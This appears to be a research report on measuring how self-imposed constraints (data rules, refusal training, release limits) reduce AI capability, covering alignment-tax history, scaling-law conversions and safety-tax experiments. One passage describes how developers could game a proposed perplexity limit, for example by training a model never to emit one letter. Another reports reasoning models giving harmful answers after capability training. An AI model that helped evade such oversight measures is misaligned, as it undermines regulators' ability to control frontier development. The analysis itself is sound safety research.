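# Measuring the capability cost of self-imposed constraints across AI developers

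## What counts as a constraint, and what it may cost

Companies that build AI models limit themselves in different ways. One refuses to train on certain text, another trains its models to decline some requests, and a third withholds a finished model from most customers. Any of these limits may leave the model less capable than it would otherwise be. Since about 2019, researchers have discussed one part of that loss as the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system behave as intended. They have studied the losses from limits on data and release much less. Developers' published scores are not enough to measure these losses, because developers also differ in money, hardware, skill and testing.

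In June 2026 Microsoft's AI division presented MAI-Thinking-1, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test made of real programming jobs from code repositories, according to its technical report (Microsoft AI, *MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026). Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 58.6%. Microsoft did not use other companies' models for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It also tried to keep AI-written text out of the first and largest stage of training.

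The 5.8-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much capability those refusals sacrificed, because the gap varies widely across benchmarks in the same set of results. Kimi led by 1.9 points on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and by 20.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Microsoft AI attributes the command-line result to a factor unrelated to distillation, the lack of training environments aimed at that kind of work. Microsoft also took Kimi's scores from Moonshot's own documentation and did not run the two models side by side.

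### How developers build and test a model

Training has two main stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. For MAI-Thinking-1, the main run covered 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, code, books, academic papers and news. Pre-training gives the model wide knowledge but no settled way of behaving, which it acquires in post-training. For this stage Microsoft relied on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training procedure strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Microsoft trained separate versions for scientific reasoning, for programming, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them.

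Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends mostly on the amount of text and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for any one token. Its main pre-training run took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. More compute usually produces a better model, so it is an obvious thing to check when two models differ in capability.

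A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its results depend on the model and on the test conditions, such as which tools the model may use and how long it may work.

### Kinds of constraint

A constraint is a limit on data, training, behaviour or release that a developer could technically ignore. A shortage of chips does not count, since no change of policy would end it.

Microsoft applies several such limits to the data for a single model. Its web crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states which crawlers may collect which pages. The company excludes sites on the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets" for piracy, as well as private customer data unless users have opted in or an agreement covers the use. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) gives two reasons for refusing distillation: a model that imitates another stays tied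 to that model's design choices, and a developer who cannot account for what shaped a model cannot fully understand its behaviour.

These rules are narrower than they may sound. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* lists synthetic (model-generated) data among the materials for post-training. The company also used a small outside model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to find near-duplicate documents. "No distillation" therefore rules out only one of the ways another company's model could shape this one, and anyone estimating how much the rule reduces capability has to know exactly what it excludes.

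Two models that Anthropic launched together in June 2026 illustrate limits on behaviour and release. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, uses separate AI systems called classifiers to check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and passes those requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards, and at launch only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

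| Constraint | What it touches | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No training on other companies' models' outputs | Data | The developer, sometimes also the other company's terms of use |
| Obeying robots.txt | Data | The developer, following an industry standard |
| Keeping to the agreed uses of a licensed dataset | Data | A contract |
| Filtering out personal information | Data | The developer and, in many countries, privacy law |
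| Rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests | Training | The developer |
| Passing cybersecurity questions to a weaker model | Behaviour at use | The developer |
| Offering Mythos 5 to selected partners only | Release | The developer, in consultation with the US government |
| Barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Release | A government order |

The right-hand column is less tidy than a table makes it look, and the last row shows why. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to the two models, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported. The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It did not require a general shutdown, a point that CADE's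 *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes explicitly. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for every customer "to ensure compliance", in the words of a company statement that LBC (2026) quoted. So the government imposed a limit on some users and the company extended it to all of them, presumably because it had no quick way to sort customers by nationality. (Anthropic has since restored both models.)

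Microsoft, by contrast, chose to exclude the "notorious markets" from its training data. A government agency compiles that list, but a site's presence on it does not by itself forbid anyone to crawl the site. Robots.txt is an intermediate case because the file cannot physically stop a crawler, but a developer that ignores it may face a lawsuit or lose a business partner. All these limits are self-imposed to some degree, which depends on how much a developer would suffer, from courts, customers or governments, for dropping them. The capability a model would gain without a limit is a separate quantity, and it can be the same whether the limit comes from conscience or from a regulator.

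### Capability cost and capability gap

The capability cost of a constraint is how much capability a developer would gain by dropping it, given the same resources. This is counterfactual because it compares the developer's existing model with one that, in most cases, nobody has built. The capability gap between two developers is much simpler. It is the difference between their models on a stated measure at a stated date.

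A little notation shows how the two relate. Let S(A) be the score of a constrained developer, S(B) the score of a rival, and S(A\*) the score the constrained developer would have reached without the constraint. Then

S(B) − S(A) = [S(A\*) − S(A)] + [S(B) − S(A\*)]

The left side is the gap. The first bracket on the right is the capability cost, and the second is the lead the rival would still have without the constraint. Published scores give only the left side, and Kimi's 5.8-point lead over Microsoft on SWE-Bench Pro is consistent with very different capability costs. If, for illustration, distillation would have added 8 points to Microsoft's score, Microsoft would have beaten Kimi by 2.2 points. If it would have added only 1 point, the other 4.8 points of the gap have some other cause.

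The cost can also be negative. Microsoft concedes that distillation is the faster way to acquire abilities, but argues that abilities acquired this way are less robust and a worse base for long further training. If that is right, refusing to distill makes the first model less capable but a later one more capable, so an estimate of the cost should state the date it applies to. A comparison at "the same resources" should also include the staff and computing time that the developer had been using for compliance, since dropping the constraint frees them to improve the model in other ways. An experiment that removes the constraint and changes nothing else won't measure that effect.

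Fable and Mythos come unusually close to the comparison the definition requires because they are the same trained model from the same developer. Anthropic reports that more than 95% of Fable sessions never trigger the fallback to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos. In offensive hacking tests with the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable made no progress. The capability cost is therefore close to zero for most users and close to total for a few, which an average over all sessions would hide. The comparison is imperfect because Fable also gives degraded answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Both models also went through the same alignment training, so comparing them can't measure the capability cost of that training.

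Comparing Fable with other companies' models would have given a misleading estimate of how its safeguards affect its capability. Fable scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Attributing these gaps to safeguards would imply that Fable's safeguards improved its programming score by more than 20 points. It is much more likely that Anthropic had a stronger model to begin with, and that its safeguards rarely affect ordinary programming.

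### Where the "alignment tax" comes from

The idea of comparing a constrained version with an unconstrained one is older than these models. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the notion to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, who had argued in 2017 that aligning an advanced AI adds significant development time. Christiano said there may be some tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is as capable as possible, and he described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

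LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, describes two extremes of the tax, which it also calls a "safety tax". With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless. According to the entry, the truth probably lies in between, and in that case Christiano sees two options. Developers and governments can become willing to accept the tax, for instance through agreements that hold competitors to the same tax. Or researchers can reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. A comment under Christiano's *AI alignment landscape*, the post that shares the talk, connects much of AI policy work to the willingness to accept the tax.

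Two years later, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tested language models with and without a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of short programming problems, the prompt made small models clearly worse, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better with it. The paper reports these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On a word-prediction test called Lambada, the prompt caused a small loss at every model size, though changing the format of the questions affected scores much more. A prompt is about the mildest intervention possible, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger ones might still reduce capability. Later researchers have measured how safety training affects reasoning, and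 their results are less encouraging.

### Leike's three kinds

By January 2023, Jan Leike, then head of alignment work at OpenAI, had written *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development effort, and time to deployment. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* had earlier divided the problem similarly, into performance, cost, and date.

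A performance tax exists when the aligned model scores lower on some ability than an unaligned baseline. Leike's main example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. During its development, scores fell on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing pre-training text into the later training. Leike's other example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with cautious safety measures that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, rivals with fewer measures, were more widely adopted. Leike notes that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

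Development taxes cover researchers' time, computing, and payment to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that amount would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the percentage shrinks as models grow more expensive. Time to deployment is the calendar time it takes to turn a pre-trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. It was about nine months for GPT-3 and had dropped to about three by the time of Leike's post, because OpenAI could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect the saving to last, because developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to evaluate.

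Leike also proposed stating a performance tax as extra computing at the time of use. If the aligned model needs T% more computing to match the baseline's performance, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computing is "best-of-n", in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 does twice the work, so its tax is 100%. By the same convention, a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks has a tax of 30%, because its average work per task is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the baseline. Leike gives this figure as 4 × 10% = 40%, which mistakenly counts the one answer per task that the baseline model also has to write. Similar conversions can express a loss in score as training compute or months of delay.

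The choice of baseline matters more than this slip. Measured against the raw pre-trained model, InstructGPT's tax was negative for most purposes, since people on average preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But a company that gave up on safety would keep the training that makes a model follow instructions and drop the refusals, rather than go back to selling a raw text predictor. Leike acknowledges that the preference figures leave out the cost of content restrictions. Measured against a model that follows instructions but doesn't refuse, the tax could well be positive.

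The tax a developer can bear depends on what the model is for. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, since customers can switch easily. AI systems used for alignment research don't have to compete for customers in this way. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%, which a developer might well accept.

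## How a loss in performance is converted into compute, time and money

Leike's percentages measure extra compute, but most experiments report a loss in benchmark points. Points from different benchmarks can't be added or compared, because the value of a point varies with the test and the score level.

Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the practical maximum near 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. GPT-4.1's gain over GPT-4 was only 3.8 points, a third of GPT-3's gain over GPT-2, but it was more than half of the 6.6 points between GPT-4's score and the practical maximum.

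The same arithmetic changes the comparison between Microsoft and Moonshot. Kimi led MAI-Thinking-1 by 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and by 1.9 points on the AIME mathematics competition. But MAI-Thinking-1 had already reached 94.5% on AIME, so Kimi's lead there meant about 35% fewer mistakes, compared with only 12% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. Which lead is larger depends on whether it is measured in points or mistakes, so an average of the two would have no clear meaning.

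Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, partly corrects for this in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. For one benchmark with a known guessing rate and ceiling, it replaces the raw score with (score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate) and counts negative results as zero. This fixes the two ends of the scale, but a point on a programming benchmark still isn't equal to a point on a mathematics benchmark. To compare losses across benchmarks, researchers usually ask how much computing, time or money it would take to recover the lost performance.

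### Loss and the scaling law

Most conversions into compute start from a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this model would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. The loss is also called "log-perplexity".

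Microsoft AI used nearly 40 private tests of this kind to guide the pre-training of MAI-Thinking-1. They take little compute because the model only scores existing text instead of writing its own. They are also less sensitive to formatting than benchmarks such as MATH and MBPP. MATH, a set of competition problems, requires answers inside a particular typesetting command, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems, mixes two conventions for line breaks. Small differences in training data can therefore change scores on these benchmarks for reasons unrelated to mathematics or programming, and an experimenter testing a data filter could mistake a lower score for a loss of capability caused by the filter.

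Microsoft combines its tests with fixed weights: 50% for code, 17.5% for mathematics, 17.5% for science and engineering, 10% for general knowledge and 5% for languages other than English. These weights reflect what the company wants from the model, so a constraint that mainly reduced general knowledge would lower the combined score only slightly.

To relate loss to compute, Microsoft fits a scaling law:

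L = f(C) = A·C^(−α) + E

In the equation L = E + A·C^(−α), L is the loss and C is the training compute, usually counted in arithmetic operations. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The remaining term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. To estimate E, A and α, Microsoft trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size, each with the same number of tokens per active parameter, and fits the curve to their losses.

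### Efficiency gain and compute multiplier

Suppose a candidate recipe reaches loss L′ at cost C′. The curve shows how much the baseline recipe would have had to spend to reach the same loss, and dividing that by what the candidate spent gives the efficiency gain:

EG = f⁻¹(L′) / C′, where f⁻¹(L′) = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α)

An efficiency gain (EG) of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30% more compute to match the candidate, and an EG below 1 means the candidate is worse. Microsoft uses the formula to choose between designs, but it works equally well for constraints if the baseline is the unconstrained recipe and the candidate is the constrained one. The compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the constrained developer needs to match the unconstrained result, is then roughly 1/EG.

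One of Microsoft's ablations shows how much the result depends on the definition of cost. MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them. Microsoft alternates these layers with ordinary ones. It tested two variants with experts in every layer, one of which had a shared expert that processes every token.

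| Variant | Efficiency gain by operations | Efficiency gain by time | Extra training time to match the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in every layer | 0.94 | 0.73 | 37% |
| Experts in every layer, one of them shared | 1.03 | 0.82 | 22% |

Both variants are close to the baseline when compute is counted in operations, with the shared-expert variant slightly better, but both are clearly worse when it is counted in hours on Microsoft's hardware. Microsoft usually counts operations because engineers have often spent years speeding up established designs, so a newer one would look bad on time alone. Time is the better measure for a budget, since a rented chip costs the same per hour however well the software uses it.

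The figures also vary by subject. Without the shared expert, the efficiency gain by operations was 0.94 on code but 0.88 on general knowledge. This comparison used small models, with up to 2.6 billion active parameters, and Microsoft runs most tests of this kind with 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. The final model had 35 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 800 tokens for each. Microsoft warns that apparent benefits often shrink as compute grows, so it repeats ablations at several sizes. Apparent losses in performance could change with size too.

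### A worked example

If A = 1 and α = 0.1 (round numbers chosen for illustration), a data filter that raises the reducible loss by 2% at C = 1 takes it from 1 to 1.02. The baseline would have reached 1.02 with 1.02^(−10) = 0.82 units of compute, so the efficiency gain is 0.82 and the compute multiplier is 1/0.82 = 1.22. Training with the filter therefore used 22% more compute than the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss.

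The exponent 1/α causes this magnification, so the multiplier is very sensitive to α. With α = 0.05, the same 2% rise would give a multiplier of 1.49. The multiplier also depends on whether the 2% rise is in the total loss or in its reducible part. If half of the total loss is irreducible, a 1% rise in the total is a 2% rise in the reducible part.

A single measurement can't show what kind of harm the filter did. It may have made every training token slightly less useful, in which case the reducible loss stays 2% higher at every scale and the multiplier stays at 1.22. Or it may have raised the floor E by 0.02. This could happen if the filter removed the only books on some subject, because the model could never learn their contents from the remaining text, however long it trained. Both cases give the same loss at C = 1. At C = 10 the baseline's reducible loss is 0.794, and adding 0.02 gives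 0.814, which the baseline would have reached with 7.8 units of compute, so the efficiency gain has fallen to 0.78.

| Training compute C | Multiplier if reducible loss is 2% higher | Multiplier if the floor is 0.02 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.22 | 1.48 |

(The right-hand column uses 1/EG, which slightly understates the compute needed when the floor has moved.)

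So one measurement supports two forecasts: the constraint's penalty could stay the same as models grow, or it could steadily increase. Testing at a second scale helps, but the measurement has to be precise, because at C = 10 the two cases predict reducible losses of 0.810 and 0.814, a difference of half a percent.

A constraint could also take more compute to offset at larger scales if the developer runs out of text. Microsoft AI found that once a model has absorbed the unique content of its dataset, additional training tokens help little. A developer whose rules leave it short of text may therefore be unable to recover the lost performance with the amount of compute the formula gives, or with any amount.

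### From compute to months and money

We can convert a compute multiplier M into a delay if we know how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data, which let each operation achieve more. If it grows g-fold a year, the delay in months is 12 × log(M) / log(g). With M = 1.22, the delay is 2.2 months if effective compute grows threefold a year, about one month if it grows tenfold, and 0.7 months if it grows thirtyfold.

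The tenfold figure is an assumption, and counts of raw operations are not enough to check it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, many of them far fewer. That limit is about sixteen times the operations used in the main run of MAI-Thinking-1. He included models that advanced the frontier, so a good part of recent progress presumably came from using compute better.

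The assumption can now be avoided for OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose a constraint raised OpenAI's loss on this sample by 0.02. Making up for it would have taken about 11 months at the old pace, but takes about a month and a half at the new one. The number of "months behind" can therefore shrink even when the constraint does the same harm to the model.

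I would trust these rates only roughly, because the recent one rests on a few months of models.

The researcher Toby Ord says the sudden bend in the curve could be a measurement artifact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of text is small.

The simplest conversion is to money. If a training run costs $50 million, a multiplier of 1.22 adds $11 million. That figure covers only the final run and excludes licence fees, the wages of people who check compliance, and any extra computing each time a customer uses the model.

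### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss describes a model after pre-training. Comparing finished models requires something built from benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of them into one number. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that can rank students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

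score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short online guide, explains that the method can place a model using any subset of the benchmarks, so nobody has to run every model on every test. The S-shaped curve also solves much of the MMLU problem, because a point gained near the top of a benchmark counts for more capability than one gained in the middle.

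Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The method assumes that one number describes a model reasonably well, so a constraint that damaged a single ability, such as chemistry, might hardly move the index.

Dividing a gap in index points by the yearly slope and multiplying by 12 gives the gap in months. Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that Epoch AI's slope for the frontier is 16.6 points a year. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking were released a week apart in November 2025. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.1 a score of 150.25 (confidence interval 148.79 to 152.00) and Kimi K2 Thinking 145.05 (142.46 to 146.93). The gap of 5.2 points is equivalent to 3.8 months. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the range is roughly two to six months, which is too wide to detect a constraint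 that sets a developer back by one month.

The slope is uncertain too. Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gain 13.3 points a year (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). Kimi is one of these models. At that pace, gaining 5.2 points takes 4.7 months (range 4.2 to 5.4). The open-weight slope estimates how long Kimi's peers will need to reach GPT-5.1, while the frontier slope estimates how long ago the leading models were at Kimi's level.

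The period used to measure the slope matters even more. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, so delays calculated from the earlier slope would be nearly twice as long. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, argues that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. On this account, losing the same number of points would have meant a delay about twice as long at Anthropic in early 2025 as a year later, and an estimate that uses an industry-wide slope would miss the change.

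### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI published its loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He thinks that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

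Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for broadly similar agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

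Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he objects to basing a limit on loss, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

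The evidence for the first objection is strong. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, according to figures in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Epoch AI's public index puts all four models within about two and a half points of Anthropic's figures, so Anthropic's choice of tests doesn't explain the pattern. The loss doesn't reflect the difference between GPT-4o and o3, which is equivalent to about 16 months of progress at the frontier slope. A constraint on post-training could reduce capability by as much without affecting the loss.

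Ivanov estimated how much progress happens outside pre-training. He fitted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their release dates and the loss of their underlying pre-trained models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about 52% of the open-weight trend. On these figures, a constraint that capped perplexity would reduce the first year's gain by at most about 6.4 index points. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would hold for closed models, or if developers under a cap put all their effort into post-training.

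Losses are also hard to compare between companies because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200, but one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 300. Their losses per token are then 0.80 and 0.67, a difference that would look like ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The two companies also measure loss on different data, so only the shapes of their published curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

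Developers could solve most of this problem by measuring loss on a common set of texts in a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as loss per character. Ivanov's estimate already adjusts for tokenizers, and it barely changed between code, web pages and other text. The problem need not arise within one company. Microsoft, for example, evaluates all its models with the same tokenizer, so an ablation there can compare losses directly.

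Even then, the model with the lower loss may not be the more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, on a series of yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 99% confident has a loss of 0.93, while a model that is right only 70% of the time but always 70% confident has a loss of 0.61. Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss, so a constraint that made a model more cautious could lower both its loss and its accuracy.

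Developers under a limit would also have reason to make their loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether an unusual tokenizer or training objective counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit were later lifted, companies could catch up quickly, and an apparent one-year delay might turn out to be much shorter.

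## What safety training does to a model's other abilities

Researchers must measure a loss of performance before they can convert it into compute or months. For safety training, they usually test a finished model's abilities, train the model to behave safely, and run the same tests again. Both versions have the same developer and pre-training, so differences between companies can't explain a change in the scores.

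Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a paper on making reasoning models safer, turn this procedure into a definition. Let θ₀ be the model's parameters before safety training and θ its parameters afterwards. J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, such as mathematics and programming. The safety tax is then

T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

A model that scored 65 before safety training and 61 afterwards has a tax of 4 points. If its score had risen from 65 to 67 instead, the tax would be zero, because the formula counts only losses.

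The formula also leaves out how much safer the model became, so a developer could get a tax of zero by doing hardly any safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring the lost ability at a fixed safety level, for example once the model gives harmful answers to no more than a stated share of test prompts. Few studies do this, so published taxes often describe models with different levels of safety.

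Comparing a model's abilities before and after safety training can also understate the capability cost, because the comparison leaves out what the developer could have achieved with the computing and staff time that the training used.

### Early results

The first large measurements concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training strengthens the answers that the second model rates highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to build InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The model did worse on public benchmarks after this training, but mixing in pre-training text mostly reversed the losses. They called RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique" because it cost little compared with pre-training and, on tasks submitted by OpenAI's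 customers, improved helpfulness more than making the model over a hundred times larger did. They also warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that the tax depended on model size. After RLHF, small models got worse on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better at "zero-shot" tests, which give the model a question and no examples, and stayed level on "few-shot" tests, which show it some solved examples first. The change came at about 10 billion parameters. RLHF on ordinary conversation even made models already trained on code better at programming.

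Yong Lin and colleagues took a different approach in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024). They traced the whole trade-off between alignment reward (the score that RLHF tries to raise) and performance on other tasks. According to Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, the best trade-offs they found came from averaging the parameters of the model before and after RLHF:

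θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ₀ + λ·θ_RLHF

Setting λ = 0 gives the original model, λ = 1 gives the fully trained one, and values in between give models that keep some of the reward and recover some of the lost ability. A refined version uses a different λ for each layer. Canale interprets the result as a sign that the tax behaves like forgetting. On that view, any narrow training will weaken abilities that the training no longer exercises, and safety training does not conflict with mathematics as such.

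### The "Safety Tax" experiment

The early studies predate reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the standard experiment on three of these models: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. All three started as the same non-reasoning model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, but learned to reason from different data.

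Huang and colleagues then trained each model on 1,000 examples from one of two safety datasets, repeating the examples five times. In DirectRefusal, every example pairs a harmful request with the same one-sentence thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In SafeChain, the examples contain long and varied reasoning about why a request is harmful. To measure harmfulness, they gave the models 1,000 new harmful prompts from the BeaverTails collection and used a separate classifier to judge the answers. They measured reasoning with the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (competition mathematics).

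| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

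Training Qwen-32B-Instruct to reason made it much better at the tests but also much more likely to give harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse on every test than before it learned to reason. On GPQA, where random guessing scores 25%, the model lost about 70% of its margin over chance.

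Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered harmfully almost twice as often as Qwen-32B-Instruct. The evidence for this smaller loss is also weaker. AIME has 30 problems, so a drop from 40% to 30% is three problems. The drop is about 14 questions out of 198 on GPQA and 21 out of 500 on MATH500. Scores fell on all three tests, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole loss, but it could easily explain a good part of it. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

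For the other two models, Huang and colleagues reported GPQA accuracy only.

| Model | GPQA before | With DirectRefusal | With SafeChain | Harmful answers before | With DirectRefusal | With SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

After training on SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points of accuracy and became no safer, which is hard to describe as a trade-off. The DeepSeek model lost almost no accuracy from the same training. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain reasoning, so the examples resembled what the smaller one would have written.

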